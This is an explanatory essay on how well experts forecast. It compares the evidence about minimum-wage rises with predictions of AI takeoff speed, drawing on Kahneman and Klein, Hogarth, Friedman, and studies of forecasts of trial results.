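# How well experts predict: minimum-wage rises and the speed of AI takeoff

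## The two questions and the argument that links them

A minimum wage is the lowest hourly pay the law allows, and economists have spent decades measuring what happens to jobs when governments raise it. AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people who try to predict its speed have very little to measure. The argument from the minimum wage is that if experts are poor at predicting the effects of raising it, despite the many studies available, they should be worse at predicting the speed of takeoff, which has few.

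The argument first appeared in a reader's comment on *Argument, intuition, and recursion*, a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. The essay describes how people can use arguments to train their intuitions when they seldom find out the right answers, and uses an imaginary economist as an example. The commenter liked the example but said their already low confidence in anyone's ability to predict things like takeoff speed had fallen slightly because of a passage by Will Wilkinson, then vice president for policy at the Niskanen Center, an American think tank.

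In *Public Policy after Utopia*, Wilkinson (2017) discussed a claim by a colleague, Jeffrey Friedman, that experts tend to be bad at predicting the effects of a single policy change, and gave a personal example. After following the academic literature on the minimum wage for almost twenty years, Wilkinson had strong intuitions about what a rise would do in various settings, but knew only that context matters a great deal and that many connected factors drive low-wage labour markets. "I can't say in advance which margin will adjust", Wilkinson wrote. A margin is anything an employer can change in response, such as staff numbers, hours, training or prices. Wilkinson added that even Nobel laureates disagree about whether a rise helps or hurts low-paid workers.

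The commenter took this to mean that twenty years of study had produced intuitions too weak to support strong predictions. There is much less direct evidence about takeoff speed than about the minimum wage, so the commenter concluded that we should be even less able to predict it.

Wilkinson had already drawn a similar inference for a different purpose. In an essay attacking political utopias, Wilkinson uses the minimum wage as the easy case, arguing that if analysts can't reliably predict what happens in one labour market, their predictions about replacing a whole political and economic system are unlikely to beat chance. The inference is mainly from a simple system to a complicated one, although Wilkinson also holds that the further a social system is from any that has existed, the more likely we are to be wrong about it. Wilkinson recommends deferring to expert consensus on empirical questions,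 so the essay is hardly a general attack on experts.

The passage is also weaker evidence than the commenter implied. The commenter presented it as typical of what economists say, but Wilkinson wrote as a policy analyst and, according to the essay, had only a weak claim to expertise. More importantly, the passage describes one person's sense of their own knowledge and contains no forecasts or outcomes. Someone who cannot say whether employers will cut hours or raise prices might still forecast the change in employment quite accurately.

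Some economists talk the same way. Cochrane (2017), in *Russ Roberts on Economic Humility*, quotes the economist Russ Roberts, who told a journalist that he had no reliable idea how many jobs the North American trade agreement NAFTA had created or destroyed. Roberts added that many professional economists have a different attitude and will tell you how many jobs a higher minimum wage will eliminate, or that it will create some. Their estimates are more useful for testing the argument than modest admissions like Roberts's, because someone can check them.

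### The argument in steps

With its unstated parts filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. Experts predict the effects of minimum-wage rises badly.
2. There is far more direct evidence about minimum-wage rises than about takeoff speed.
3. Direct evidence is what makes expert prediction good, so experts with less of it predict worse.
4. The two questions are alike in every other respect that affects how well experts predict.
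5. Therefore, experts predict takeoff speed even worse than they predict the effects of minimum-wage rises.

There is clearly more evidence about minimum-wage rises than about AI takeoff, which has no past cases to study. *Own-Wage Elasticity* (Dube and Zipperer, 2024) covers 88 studies of minimum-wage rises published or circulated since 1992, and its list is selective.

Three of the premises need evidence. One is that experts predict minimum-wage effects badly, which can be tested by comparing their forecasts with outcomes. Another is a general claim about expertise, that direct evidence is what makes prediction good. Perhaps quick correction matters more, or a sound theory, or a system simple enough to follow. The last is that the two questions are otherwise alike. The commenter did least to defend this premise, and it is the easiest to overlook because the comment never states it.

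Without the claim that minimum-wage forecasts are bad, it would still follow that takeoff forecasts are worse, since less evidence would still mean worse predictions. But the argument would no longer show how bad takeoff forecasts are. If economists' forecasts were off by very little, takeoff forecasts could be a good deal worse and still be useful.

The argument is also in some tension with itself. If decades of studies really have left experts unable to predict what a minimum-wage rise will do, then plentiful direct evidence has not helped them much, and it is less obvious that the lack of such evidence is what would ruin a takeoff forecast. A defender can reply that the evidence helped, though not enough, and that forecasts made without it would have been even worse. That may be right, but it depends on how much a body of studies improves accuracy, which Wilkinson's passage cannot settle.

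### Why economists disagree about the minimum wage

The familiar case against a minimum wage comes from the competitive model of the labour market. In this model, many employers compete for many workers, and the wage settles where employers want to buy as much work as workers want to sell. A minimum above that wage makes labour more expensive, so employers buy less of it, and some people who would have worked at the old wage have no job. A UCLA Anderson Review primer on the subject quotes John Boehner, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, as saying that when you raise the price of employment, "you get less of it." In the same primer, the economist Ed Leamer calls this "model-driven thinking", meaning that the conclusion comes from the model one starts with.

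A different model can lead to a different conclusion. Suppose a café employs ten people at $10 an hour and could attract an eleventh only by offering $11, which it would then have to pay everyone. The eleventh worker would cost the café $21 an hour: $11 in wages plus an extra dollar for each of the other ten. If that worker would bring in $15 an hour, the café does not hire. If the government sets a minimum wage of $11, the café must pay its ten existing staff $11 anyway, so an eleventh worker adds only $11 an hour and is worth hiring. Economists call this wage-setting power monopsony. Even under monopsony, a minimum wage can be too high for the café to hire the eleventh worker. At $16 an hour, that worker would again cost more than the $15 they bring in.

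For a long time, the competitive account had few rivals. In *The Elusive Employment Effect of the Minimum Wage*, Manning (2021) recalls a strong academic consensus in the late 1980s that minimum wages cost jobs, which a wave of new research began to undermine in the early 1990s. Manning thinks researchers can easily find an effect on wages but struggle to find a negative one on employment. One explanation is that competition in labour markets is far from perfect. Another is that labour costs rise by less than the wage does, for instance because better-paid workers quit less often and the employer spends less on replacing them. Manning accepts that a high enough minimum wage would destroy jobs. Economists disagree about where that point lies and what happens below it, and theory alone does not give the answer.

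To compare the effects of different minimum-wage rises, economists need to account for how much each one raised pay. The own-wage elasticity does this by dividing the percentage change in a group's employment by the percentage change the policy caused in its average wage. If the elasticity is −0.13 and a new minimum raises restaurant workers' average pay by 10 percent, restaurant jobs fall by 1.3 percent.

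Dube and Zipperer use a made-up example to show why the division matters. In one study, restaurant employment falls by 0.10 percent for each 1 percent rise in the legal minimum, and in another, retail employment falls by only 0.02 percent. The restaurant job loss is five times as large, but restaurant workers' pay also rose five times as much, so both groups have an own-wage elasticity of −0.20. In a perfectly competitive market, this elasticity is negative because it reflects how sharply employers cut back on labour as it gets more expensive. Where employers have the power to set wages, it should be closer to zero and can be positive.

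### What takeoff speed means

Takeoff speed is how fast AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it or, in another usage, how fast its effects on the world accelerate. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a continuous acceleration spread across many groups is more likely than a fast takeoff, which would look like a breakthrough inside a small group. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Christiano inherited the gradual view from the economist Robin Hanson, who was defending it in 2008. Takeoff speed matters for safety. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains in its textbook that steady progress might give people more warning and more time to prepare, while AI that speeds up its own improvement would call for different strategies.

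### What a forecast can get right

For this argument, direct evidence means measurements of the same kind of event as the one being predicted. For the minimum wage, those events are earlier rises. *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs*, by Cengiz, Dube and colleagues, examines 138 rises in US states between 1979 and 2016. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in places that raised the minimum with the change over the same period in places that did not.

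Measuring the effect of a minimum-wage rise requires a comparison with places that didn't raise theirs, because counting jobs before and after the rise doesn't show what the rise did. Suppose a state has 200,000 low-wage jobs when it raises its minimum and 204,000 a year later, while such jobs grew by 3 percent in similar states that left the minimum alone. Without the rise, the state would have had about 206,000. That figure is the counterfactual, which has to be estimated because nobody can observe it. The treatment effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which here is a loss of about 2,000 jobs even though employment went up. So the outcome used to check a minimum-wage forecast is itself an estimate, with its own error. A forecast of takeoff speed is easier to check in this one respect, because it concerns what will happen rather than the difference that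 one law makes.

Good minimum-wage forecasts state the direction, size and timing of an effect, and can be wrong about any of them. In *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023), the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, examined a proposal to raise the federal minimum from $7.25 an hour to $17 by July 2029. Its average estimate was that in an average week of 2029, 0.7 million more people, or 0.4 percent of the workforce, would be jobless than under existing law. Congress did not pass the bill, so the forecast can't be tested.

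The usual way to score a forecast of size is absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, whether the forecast was too high or too low. If such a law actually led to a loss of 0.2 million jobs, a forecast of a 0.7 million loss would have an absolute error of 0.5 million.

When an effect is small, a forecast that gets its direction wrong can be closer to the truth than one that gets it right. If the true effect is a loss of 0.1 million jobs, a forecaster who predicts a gain of 0.1 million has the direction wrong but is off by only 0.2 million. Another who predicts a loss of 1.5 million has the direction right but is off by 1.4 million. Anyone who grades economists on direction alone will prefer the second forecaster, which seems wrong given the much larger error. This problem matters for the minimum wage, where much of the dispute is about whether the effect on jobs differs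 from zero.

Forecasters can also state how sure they are, and calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, quotes an earlier Congressional Budget Office report on a $15 federal minimum by 2025, in which the office gave a two-thirds chance that the change in employment would lie between about zero and a loss of 3.7 million workers. A single range cannot be well or badly calibrated, but if the office published thirty like it and was well calibrated, about twenty would contain the true figure. Ranges that wide might still be of little use to a legislator, since this one covers both a harmless law and one that eliminates millions of jobs.

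The two questions differ most in timing. The law sets the date of a minimum-wage rise, but how long employers take to adjust is uncertain. In the takeoff debate, hardly anybody disputes the direction, and forecasters are mostly trying to predict timing. The date takeoff begins is separate from its speed. A forecaster who puts the start ten years too late may still be right that takeoff, once it begins, takes two years rather than twenty.

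## When trained intuition deserves trust

Psychologists who study expertise think good prediction depends most on whether an expert has practised on similar cases and found out soon afterwards whether each judgement was right. An expert can lack that kind of practice even in a field full of published studies. The argument from the minimum wage rests on a different assumption, that direct evidence is what makes expert prediction good.

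### Practice and feedback

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein approached expert intuition from opposite sides. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if they saw no flaw. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, then learned from the training school that his assessments had predicted almost nothing. The two compared their views in a 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

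Kahneman and Klein both accept Herbert Simon's idea that intuition is recognition. By one estimate, a chess master knows between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns on sight, and a good move comes to mind because the position contains some of them. This works only if the environment offers cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the expert has had enough practice, with quick, clear feedback, to learn them. A nurse who senses that a newborn has an infection before the blood test comes back has had both advantages. A trader who picks individual shares has no reliable cues to learn, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein think long-range political forecasting lacks reliable cues too, largely because of Philip Tetlock's study of political experts. They don't require certainty, since a skilled poker player loses many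 hands but still makes better bets than a beginner.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition deserves trust. Confidence depends heavily on how consistent the available information is, so a coherent story based on weak evidence can feel like knowledge. Kahneman still felt that he understood each candidate after he had seen the results.

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers had paid too little attention to the task the expert faces. His review found skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. For example, an auditor may be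 expert at checking accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting fraud.

Kahneman and Klein think most experts are skilled at some parts of their work and not others. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether economists are experts on the minimum wage in general. An economist could be very good at estimating what a past rise did but have no skill at forecasting the effects of the next one. Similarly, an AI researcher who can tell which experiments will work next month may know no more than anyone else about the speed of takeoff.

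### How the two questions compare

Shanteau's work also gives a checklist of features that help or hinder experts. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) applied it to predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and found that the only feature clearly in the forecasters' favour was that everybody expects some errors. Several of the same features distinguish forecasts about a minimum-wage rise from forecasts about AI takeoff.

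| Experts do better when | Minimum-wage rise | Takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|
| the task repeats | Many past rises, in different places and years | No past case |
| feedback comes soon | Estimates take years, and economists dispute them | None on takeoff itself, some on the AI progress leading up to it |
| they judge things rather than behaviour | Behaviour of employers, workers and customers | Partly how software improves with research, partly what companies and governments do |
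| the problem breaks into parts | Pay, jobs, hours and prices, all measurable | Parts that are easy to name but often hard to measure |
| the thing they judge holds still | Labour markets usually change slowly | AI methods change from year to year |

Takeoff does worse on most of these, as the commenter would expect. But the minimum wage does badly on feedback, which is probably the most important of them. A fire commander sees within minutes whether the roof holds. An economist who forecasts the effect of a rise may wait years for an estimate, and another economist may then publish a different one. Wilkinson knew the research well, but reading studies is different from making forecasts and finding out whether they were right. Neither economists nor takeoff forecasters have had the practice that trained intuition needs by Kahneman and Klein's standard.

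Economists do have data they can calculate with. Kahneman and Klein accept that a formula can pick up regularities too weak for people to learn from experience. They cite a review of 136 studies that compared formulas with human judges, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the judges in 8, with no difference in 65. Formulas have an advantage partly because, unlike people, they give the same fact the same weight every time.

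A formula needs a measurable outcome and a body of similar cases, and it fails if conditions change too much. The minimum wage roughly meets these requirements. Anyone can take an average own-wage elasticity from past studies and multiply it by the expected rise in pay to estimate the effect on employment. Nobody can do this for takeoff because there are no past takeoffs to average. Direct evidence therefore matters mainly because it lets people replace intuition with arithmetic, which might work well even if economists' intuitions about the minimum wage were poor.

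Armstrong and Sotala had reached a more general version of the commenter's conclusion six years earlier. They reasoned that social scientists can run some repeatable experiments, so any prediction about AI should get less credence than any prediction in social science. But they immediately called this "somewhat over-harsh", because some AI forecasters make claims that people can test along the way.

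Their paper is better known for reporting that experts' AI timelines looked just like non-experts'. That finding was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced it to a spreadsheet column that recorded how people had reached their predictions, which had been misread as recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The checklist doesn't depend on the finding, but while it gives a reason to expect poor forecasts, it doesn't measure how poor they are. AI Impacts, the research group that published the correction, guesses that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but could still be fairly informative.

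### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Sometimes feedback is plentiful and misleading. In the early twentieth century, a doctor in New York became known for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. He felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid, and he was invariably right because he was infecting them with his unwashed hands. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the story to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment.

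Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, make the idea more precise by comparing the cases people learn from with the cases they have to predict. The two match in a kind environment, apart from random error, and differ systematically in a wicked one. A manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never sees how the others would have performed, so he or she can't learn from experience how well the test works. Predicting beyond the range of past data is wicked in the same way. More experience usually helps with random error, but more cases of the wrong kind may not help at all.

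A modest rise in one state's minimum wage is much like the rises economists have already studied, so they are predicting in a fairly kind learning environment, though a noisy one. The environment was probably less kind for the bill to set a $17 federal minimum, because it would have more than doubled the existing federal minimum across the whole country.

Takeoff is almost by definition a wicked environment, because forecasters have learned from AI progress that came mostly from human researchers and must predict what happens once AI does that work. The mismatch should shrink as AI takes on more of the research. Hogarth and colleagues also allow that a changing environment can be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons. So a forecaster would be in a much better position with good evidence that AI progress will follow the same law before and during takeoff,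 but that evidence is hard to get beforehand.

### Practising on arguments

Forecasters who can't practise on takeoffs could perhaps practise on arguments instead. Christiano's essay describes how this might work, using an imaginary economist who wants to know how a steel tariff would affect employment. The economist builds a simple textbook model and calculates the answer. After solving many similar models, the economist can guess the result of a new one without doing the calculation.

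Those guesses make harder questions manageable. Suppose the economist wonders whether the answer would change if workers took months to find new jobs, or if the model left out something else that matters. Working through every variation would take too long, but an economist with trained intuition can guess which ones would change the conclusion and concentrate on those. With enough practice, the economist also learns to predict which assumptions a result depends on. Better intuitions lead to better models, whose answers improve the intuitions further.

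The café in the monopsony example turned away an eleventh worker because it would have had to raise everyone else's pay too. If it could pay the newcomer $11 an hour and leave the others at $10, the eleventh worker would cost only $11 an hour and bring in $15. The café would then hire that worker without any minimum wage, so a minimum of $11 would create no job there. An economist who has worked through a few such cases learns to check early whether employers must pay new and existing staff the same.

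Christiano says most of his intuitions about the future come from a process like this. For example, he breaks the question of takeoff speed into smaller ones. One is how much to infer from the difference between chimpanzees and humans, which leads to the question of how far evolution was selecting for the abilities that changed so abruptly. He answers most of these by intuition and examines a few in depth. When a closer look changes his answer, he also adjusts the intuition that produced the original answer. He thinks this adjustment matters far more than the new answer, because the same intuition affects many other questions.

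Christiano acknowledges that the economist's method can only reveal what the textbook assumptions already imply, although it may do so much sooner. An economist who could observe thousands of real interventions should learn from those instead, so Christiano recommends the method for subjects where such data are scarce. He says he has little empirical evidence that it works, and that getting some would be a massive project. A reader of the essay suggested starting by writing down two ways of reasoning about a question like the chimpanzee one, precisely enough to apply them to other questions. Someone who hadn't seen them would then choose test questions with known answers, to see which way gets more of them right.

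Other research gives the method some support by suggesting that people can learn from simulated cases. In experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people watched the outcomes of a simulated random process one after another. Hogarth and colleagues report that participants judged the odds quite accurately on problems that people usually get wrong. But the experimenters knew the true odds and built the simulation to match them, whereas nobody knows whether a model of takeoff matches the real thing. Practising on models is a kind environment for learning what the models imply, but it may be a wicked one for learning what will happen. Someone who keeps adjusting their beliefs until they fit together will probably become more confident whether or not the models match reality.

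People were complaining about the gap between intuition and argument in AI debates before Christiano wrote. *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, a forum post from around 2012, discusses a remark by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had been debating Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group. Goertzel said that people at the institute felt strongly that advanced AI would be dangerous, but that their arguments showed only that it "might plausibly kill everyone". He admitted that he, too, was convinced that his own project, OpenCog, could reach human-level intelligence and turn out benevolent, but could argue only that this was plausible.

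On Christiano's account, an intuition may condense hundreds of small arguments, so any single argument that its owner can write down will look weak beside it. Kahneman and Klein offer a less flattering explanation, in which the intuition feels strong because it fits everything else the person believes. We can't tell which explanation is right from how strong the intuition feels. The forum post proposes that bystanders judge each side's intuitions by how they probably arose, how many people share them and how accurate the same people's past intuitions were. In the discussion below the post, one participant recalls that Goertzel had run an AI company during the dot-com boom and believed it was close to success when the bubble burst. That is only one case, but the accuracy of past intuitions is the right kind of evidence to ask for.

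### Friedman's case against prediction

Jeffrey Friedman, the colleague whose claim about policy predictions Wilkinson repeated, attributes the problem to the people whose behaviour experts try to predict. His *Power Without Knowledge* (2019) criticises technocracy, by which he means any attempt to solve a society's social and economic problems through policy, whether experts or ordinary voters make the decisions. Gunn (2020) sympathetically summarises his reasoning in *Political Epistemology Beyond Democratic Theory*. People act on how they interpret their situation, which depends on the ideas they have met over a lifetime. Those ideas differ from person to person, and experts can't observe them. A policy can therefore have effects nobody intended, because people understood it differently from one another or from the expert who designed it.

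Economists are Friedman's chief example, because they expect people to respond predictably to incentives. In Kevin Corcoran's summary of the book for Econlib, an economics website, the objection is that an incentive does nothing unless people notice it, and even then an economist has to know what they will think it gives them reason to do. For example, two café owners might face the same rise in the minimum wage. One cuts staff hours because she believes customers will leave if prices go up, while the other raises prices because he believes customers come for the service. Their costs rise equally, so an economist can't predict their responses from the cost alone. This is much like Wilkinson's complaint about not knowing which margin will adjust.

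Friedman also argues that learning more can make experts worse. They tend to notice and remember what fits their existing view, so the more they know, the more support they seem to have for it. According to Gunn, Friedman calls this the "spiral of conviction".

Friedman's example of political bias among economists is the minimum wage. After the economists David Card and Alan Krueger published a famous paper suggesting that a rise could increase employment, 78 percent of the empirical studies in the next 13 years still found that minimum wages cause unemployment. Yet according to the figures Econlib quotes from the book, the share of surveyed economists who opposed raising the minimum fell from 90 percent in 1978 to 46 percent in 2000. Friedman suggests that liberal sympathies carried opinion further than the evidence justified. The timing weakens this comparison, because Card and Krueger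 published in 1994 and economists who answered the 2000 survey could not have read many of those studies. The surveys also measured which policy economists favoured, not how well they forecast.

A more basic reply to Friedman is that a forecaster of total employment doesn't need to know what each employer thinks. Suppose 30 of every 100 equally large cafés respond to a rise by cutting a tenth of their staff, and the rest raise prices instead. Jobs fall by 3 percent. If similar falls followed several earlier rises, a forecaster can use them to predict the next one. Friedman would answer that the next group of owners may have different ideas, and that such differences don't behave like random noise. But he accepts that schools, mass media and social norms give people many ideas in common. Researchers can measure how much the effects of a rise vary from place to place.

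Several critics replied to the book in a symposium that Gunn introduces. Robert Reamer argued that a shared language makes people's ideas more alike than Friedman allows, and Oscar Larsson argued that social structures do too. Julian Reiss took the differences seriously but thought researchers could still make progress towards laws of behaviour. In *Social Science and the Problem of Interpretation*, Lerner argued instead that Friedman may have understated the problem. Étienne Brown and Zoe Phillips Williams pointed out that in a desperate enough situation a policy may be worth trying even if nobody knows whether it will work.

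Reamer and Jonathan Benson also applied the argument to Friedman's own proposal. He would rely less on policy and give people the means to leave situations that make them unhappy, for instance by redistributing wealth so they can afford to quit a bad job. Setting the necessary taxes also requires predicting behaviour. Friedman concedes this in the book, but thinks his system would need fewer such predictions.

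The most useful reply for judging forecasts came from Zeynep Pamuk, who wanted evidence of how much difficulty these differences cause. Friedman doesn't provide it. He gives a reason to expect technocrats to make mistakes, but says nobody can know in advance how large those mistakes will be or whether they will outweigh the good that policy does. In his long reply to the critics, *Political Epistemology, Technocracy, and Political Anthropology* (2020), he objects, according to Gunn, that most of them still look for causes that affect everyone alike and so miss ideas that vary from person to person.

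### What each theory leads us to expect

If Kahneman and Klein are right, economists' unaided guesses about a minimum-wage rise should do no better than a simple calculation from past studies, and the most confident economists often won't be the most accurate. People who forecast AI progress should do best on questions that come up often and resolve within months. Shanteau's work suggests they should also do better if they break a large question into parts they can check.

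If Hogarth and colleagues are right, forecasters' errors should grow, and tend to fall in the same direction, when a minimum wage or an AI system moves beyond past experience. Averaging many people's forecasts cancels errors in different directions, but it can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. If averaging helps a great deal, the environment is probably kinder than it looks, in the sense that past experience is a better guide to the new cases.

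Christiano's method is harder to test because he offers it for subjects where answers are scarce. It would gain support if people who had worked through the relevant theory and arguments predicted new results better than equally able people who hadn't, when neither group had seen data from similar cases.

Friedman's argument implies that minimum-wage forecasts should often miss despite all the studies, and that the best-informed economists may be the most stubborn about their errors. What millions of strangers believe influences the effect of a wage law much more than it influences how fast software improves for a given amount of research. So if Friedman is right, the technical side of takeoff could be easier to predict than the effects of a minimum-wage rise, at least in this respect, while the reactions of companies and governments would be just as hard to predict.

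## Expert forecasts of trial results

A clean way to test expert judgement about policy is to describe a trial to experts, ask them to predict the result, and compare their predictions with what the trial finds. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign the treatment by lot, so the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance at the start, and the untreated group shows what would have happened without the treatment. Economists who study a minimum-wage rise have to estimate this from other places, and a forecaster who turns out wrong can dispute the estimate. A trial leaves much less room for dispute. Every forecaster also answers the same question about the same people and has to give a number before hearing the result, so hindsight can't affect the forecast.

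Social scientists now collect forecasts of trial results fairly often. In *Predicting Social Science Results*, Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025) found 104 papers since 2015 that report such forecasts. Together, the papers cover more than 3,000 outcomes and 41,000 forecasters.

### The average forecast and the individual one

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists who study behaviour, to forecast the results of an experiment with a deliberately dull task. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Each worker had one of 18 sets of instructions, which differed in essentially one paragraph. Some offered a bonus for every 100 points, some offered money to a charity instead, and some offered no money but used other kinds of motivation, such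 as a comparison with peers.

The academics saw the average scores for three versions (no bonus, one cent and ten cents per 100 points) and forecast the scores for the other 15. DellaVigna and Pope could not leak those 15 results because they did not look at them until the academics had answered.

As a group, the academics predicted the scores well. The correlation between their average forecast and the actual scores was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The average forecast missed by about 93 points, or 5 percent of a typical score, while individual academics missed by 169 points, or 8 percent. The average forecast was more accurate than 96 percent of the academics.

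An average can beat nearly everyone in it because people's errors partly cancel. Suppose the true score is 1,900 and two experts forecast 1,800 and 2,040. They miss by 100 and 140 points, but their average, 1,920, misses by only 20. For squared errors there is an exact rule:

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average forecast + variance of their forecasts

The variance measures how much the forecasters disagree. In the example, the individuals' squared errors are 10,000 and 19,600, which average 14,800. The average forecast has a squared error of 400, and the variance is 14,400 because each expert is 120 points from the average. The squared error of a group's average forecast can never exceed the average squared error of its members, and averaging helps most when they disagree. If both experts had forecast 1,800, averaging would not have reduced the error.

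Most of the gain from averaging forecasts comes from the first few people. Averages of five randomly chosen academics missed by 114 points and averages of 20 missed by 99, which is nearly as good as all 208. The academics shared most of the remaining error, so asking more of them would not have removed it. In a typical version of the task, 37 percent of the academics beat the average forecast, but they were usually different people each time.

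These results make Wilkinson's confession less worrying, because one person's forecast is a poor measure of what a profession knows. A legislator who averaged five economists' forecasts would probably do much better than one who relied on a single economist, however eminent.

### What expertise adds

More eminent academics did not forecast better in the button-pressing study. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Academics with more citations made slightly larger errors, although the academics had expected their most-cited colleagues to do best. Those who had published on delayed rewards were no better at forecasting what happened when the bonus came late, and experience of running studies with online workers made no difference either. Economics PhD students were at least as accurate as the academics.

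People with less training in economics made larger errors. Undergraduates were slightly worse than the academics, MBA students clearly worse and online workers much worse, mainly because many of them guessed too low for every version of the task. But all three groups ranked the versions as well as the academics did. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the forecasts with the order of the results, was about 0.4 for individuals in every group. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged each group's forecasts, it rose to 0.95 for the online workers and 0.83 for the academics.

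The best predictor of someone's accuracy was their accuracy on another question. Non-experts whose forecast for one simple bonus was 100 points closer to the result were on average 30 points closer on everything else, compared with only 9 points for academics.

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, looked for the same patterns in a much wider range of research. They analysed the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post a study and invite forecasts of its findings. The projects attracted 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results to compare with the forecasts. As before, the average forecast was a good guide to the actual effect. Academics were more accurate than other people, but experts in a study's own field were no more accurate than other academics. A panel of motivated regulars did better than average,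 but frequent participation alone was not associated with greater accuracy. Kahneman and Klein would expect this if the forecasters got little feedback.

On the platform, more confident forecasters were less accurate. Vivalt (2025) attributed this to a group of overconfident people and noted that most earlier research had found the opposite. For example, in the button-pressing study, the more confident PhD students, MBA students and online workers made more accurate forecasts.

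In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 professional economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households to forecast the results of a large experiment on education policy. The economists were far more accurate than the households about both average outcomes and treatment effects.

The findings are compatible because the studies compared different groups. DellaVigna and Pope compared professors with other professors, all of whom know how such experiments work and roughly how large their effects tend to be. Most households don't know this. Even the non-experts in the button-pressing study were far from representative of the public. The undergraduates had all taken some economics, the online workers knew the setting from experience, and both groups saw three real results before making any forecasts. Grewenig and colleagues found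 that giving households a well-chosen number to start from improved their forecasts about as much as a university education did. So general training seems to help a great deal, especially with predicting the size of effects, while specialising further seems to help very little.

Academics who had written papers on a topic forecast no better than their colleagues, though they had presumably worked through more of its theory. This is weak evidence against Christiano's idea that people can train their intuitions by working through arguments. It isn't a proper test, because the colleagues also knew plenty of theory and everyone had some data.

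### Expecting too much

DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that forecasters overestimate treatment effects on average. Evans and colleagues estimated the size of this error in a preliminary analysis of raw forecasts from 34 studies. The average forecast of a treatment effect was too high by a mean of 0.10 standard deviations (SD) and a median of 0.12. On a school test with an SD of 15 points, 0.10 SD is 1.5 points, and many policies have real effects no larger than this.

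In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) reanalysed five studies with 640 forecasters, including the academics from the button-pressing study. Three of the studies tested nudges, small changes to how people receive information or face a choice.

| What the trials tested | Forecasters | Average forecast | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 nudges to exercise more | 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies | 2.5 extra gym visits a week | About one extra visit every six weeks |
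| 22 sets of text messages about flu vaccination | 24 professors and graduate students | 4.5 more vaccinations per 100 people | 2.1 more per 100 |
| 126 trials by two large US nudge units | 237 behavioural scientists | 4.98 percentage points more people do what the nudge encourages | 1.61 percentage points more |

Bowen found that in all three, someone who predicted no effect from any nudge would have had much smaller squared errors than the scientists. In the button-pressing study, a rule that joined the three known scores with straight lines, and so assumed that only pay matters, predicted at least as well as the academics. We would expect this from Kahneman and Klein's work.

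Bowen scored the scientists one at a time, but even the average of their forecasts would have done worse than predicting zero for every nudge-unit trial. Averaging removes disagreement between forecasters, but if their forecasts are too high overall, the average forecast's squared error can't be smaller than the square of that overestimate. In the nudge-unit trials the overestimate was 3.37 percentage points, so the squared error would have been at least 11.4. Averaging could therefore have greatly reduced the individual scientists' average squared error of about 55, but not to the 7.5 from predicting zero every time. The same calculation favours zero in the other two sets of trials, narrowly for the flu messages and by a huge margin for exercise.

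An average forecast can be informative and still be less accurate than predicting zero effect every time. If a forecaster makes every effect three times too large, the forecasts still show which effects are largest, and dividing them by three corrects their size. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend this kind of correction, along with giving more weight to people who have been accurate before. Working out how far to shrink a forecast requires a stock of earlier forecasts with known results, which nobody has for AI takeoff.

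The forecasts may also be less informative than the button-pressing study suggests. Across many different studies, Evans and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between average forecasts and measured effects. DellaVigna and Pope's 0.77 is probably near the highest correlation to expect, because it came from 15 versions of a single task and the forecasters had already seen three results from that task. Evans and colleagues also tested whether forecasts could be used to pick the better of two policies, and found that some ways of combining them did better than chance.

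Researchers probably overestimate effects partly because they learn from published studies, and journals prefer large, clear effects. Bowen cites an estimate that the academic literature overstates the effects of nudges by a factor of six. In Hogarth's terms, that literature is a wicked environment to learn from. Scientists who had run more than five nudge trials still overestimated by 2.20 percentage points. They appeared to do better than the novices, but the difference could have been due to chance.

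Strong contrary evidence doesn't always improve forecasts either. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, Ahrenshop and colleagues asked 280 academics and policy researchers to predict the results of a trial in Pakistan in which provincial politicians recorded phone messages for their constituents. Some messages ended with a question that people could answer by pressing a key. The trial tested whether the calls changed what people thought of their politician or of the government. Neither a small pilot nor the full trial found an effect. The average forecasts were often more than five times the measured effects, though the ratio is so large partly because the effects were close to zero.

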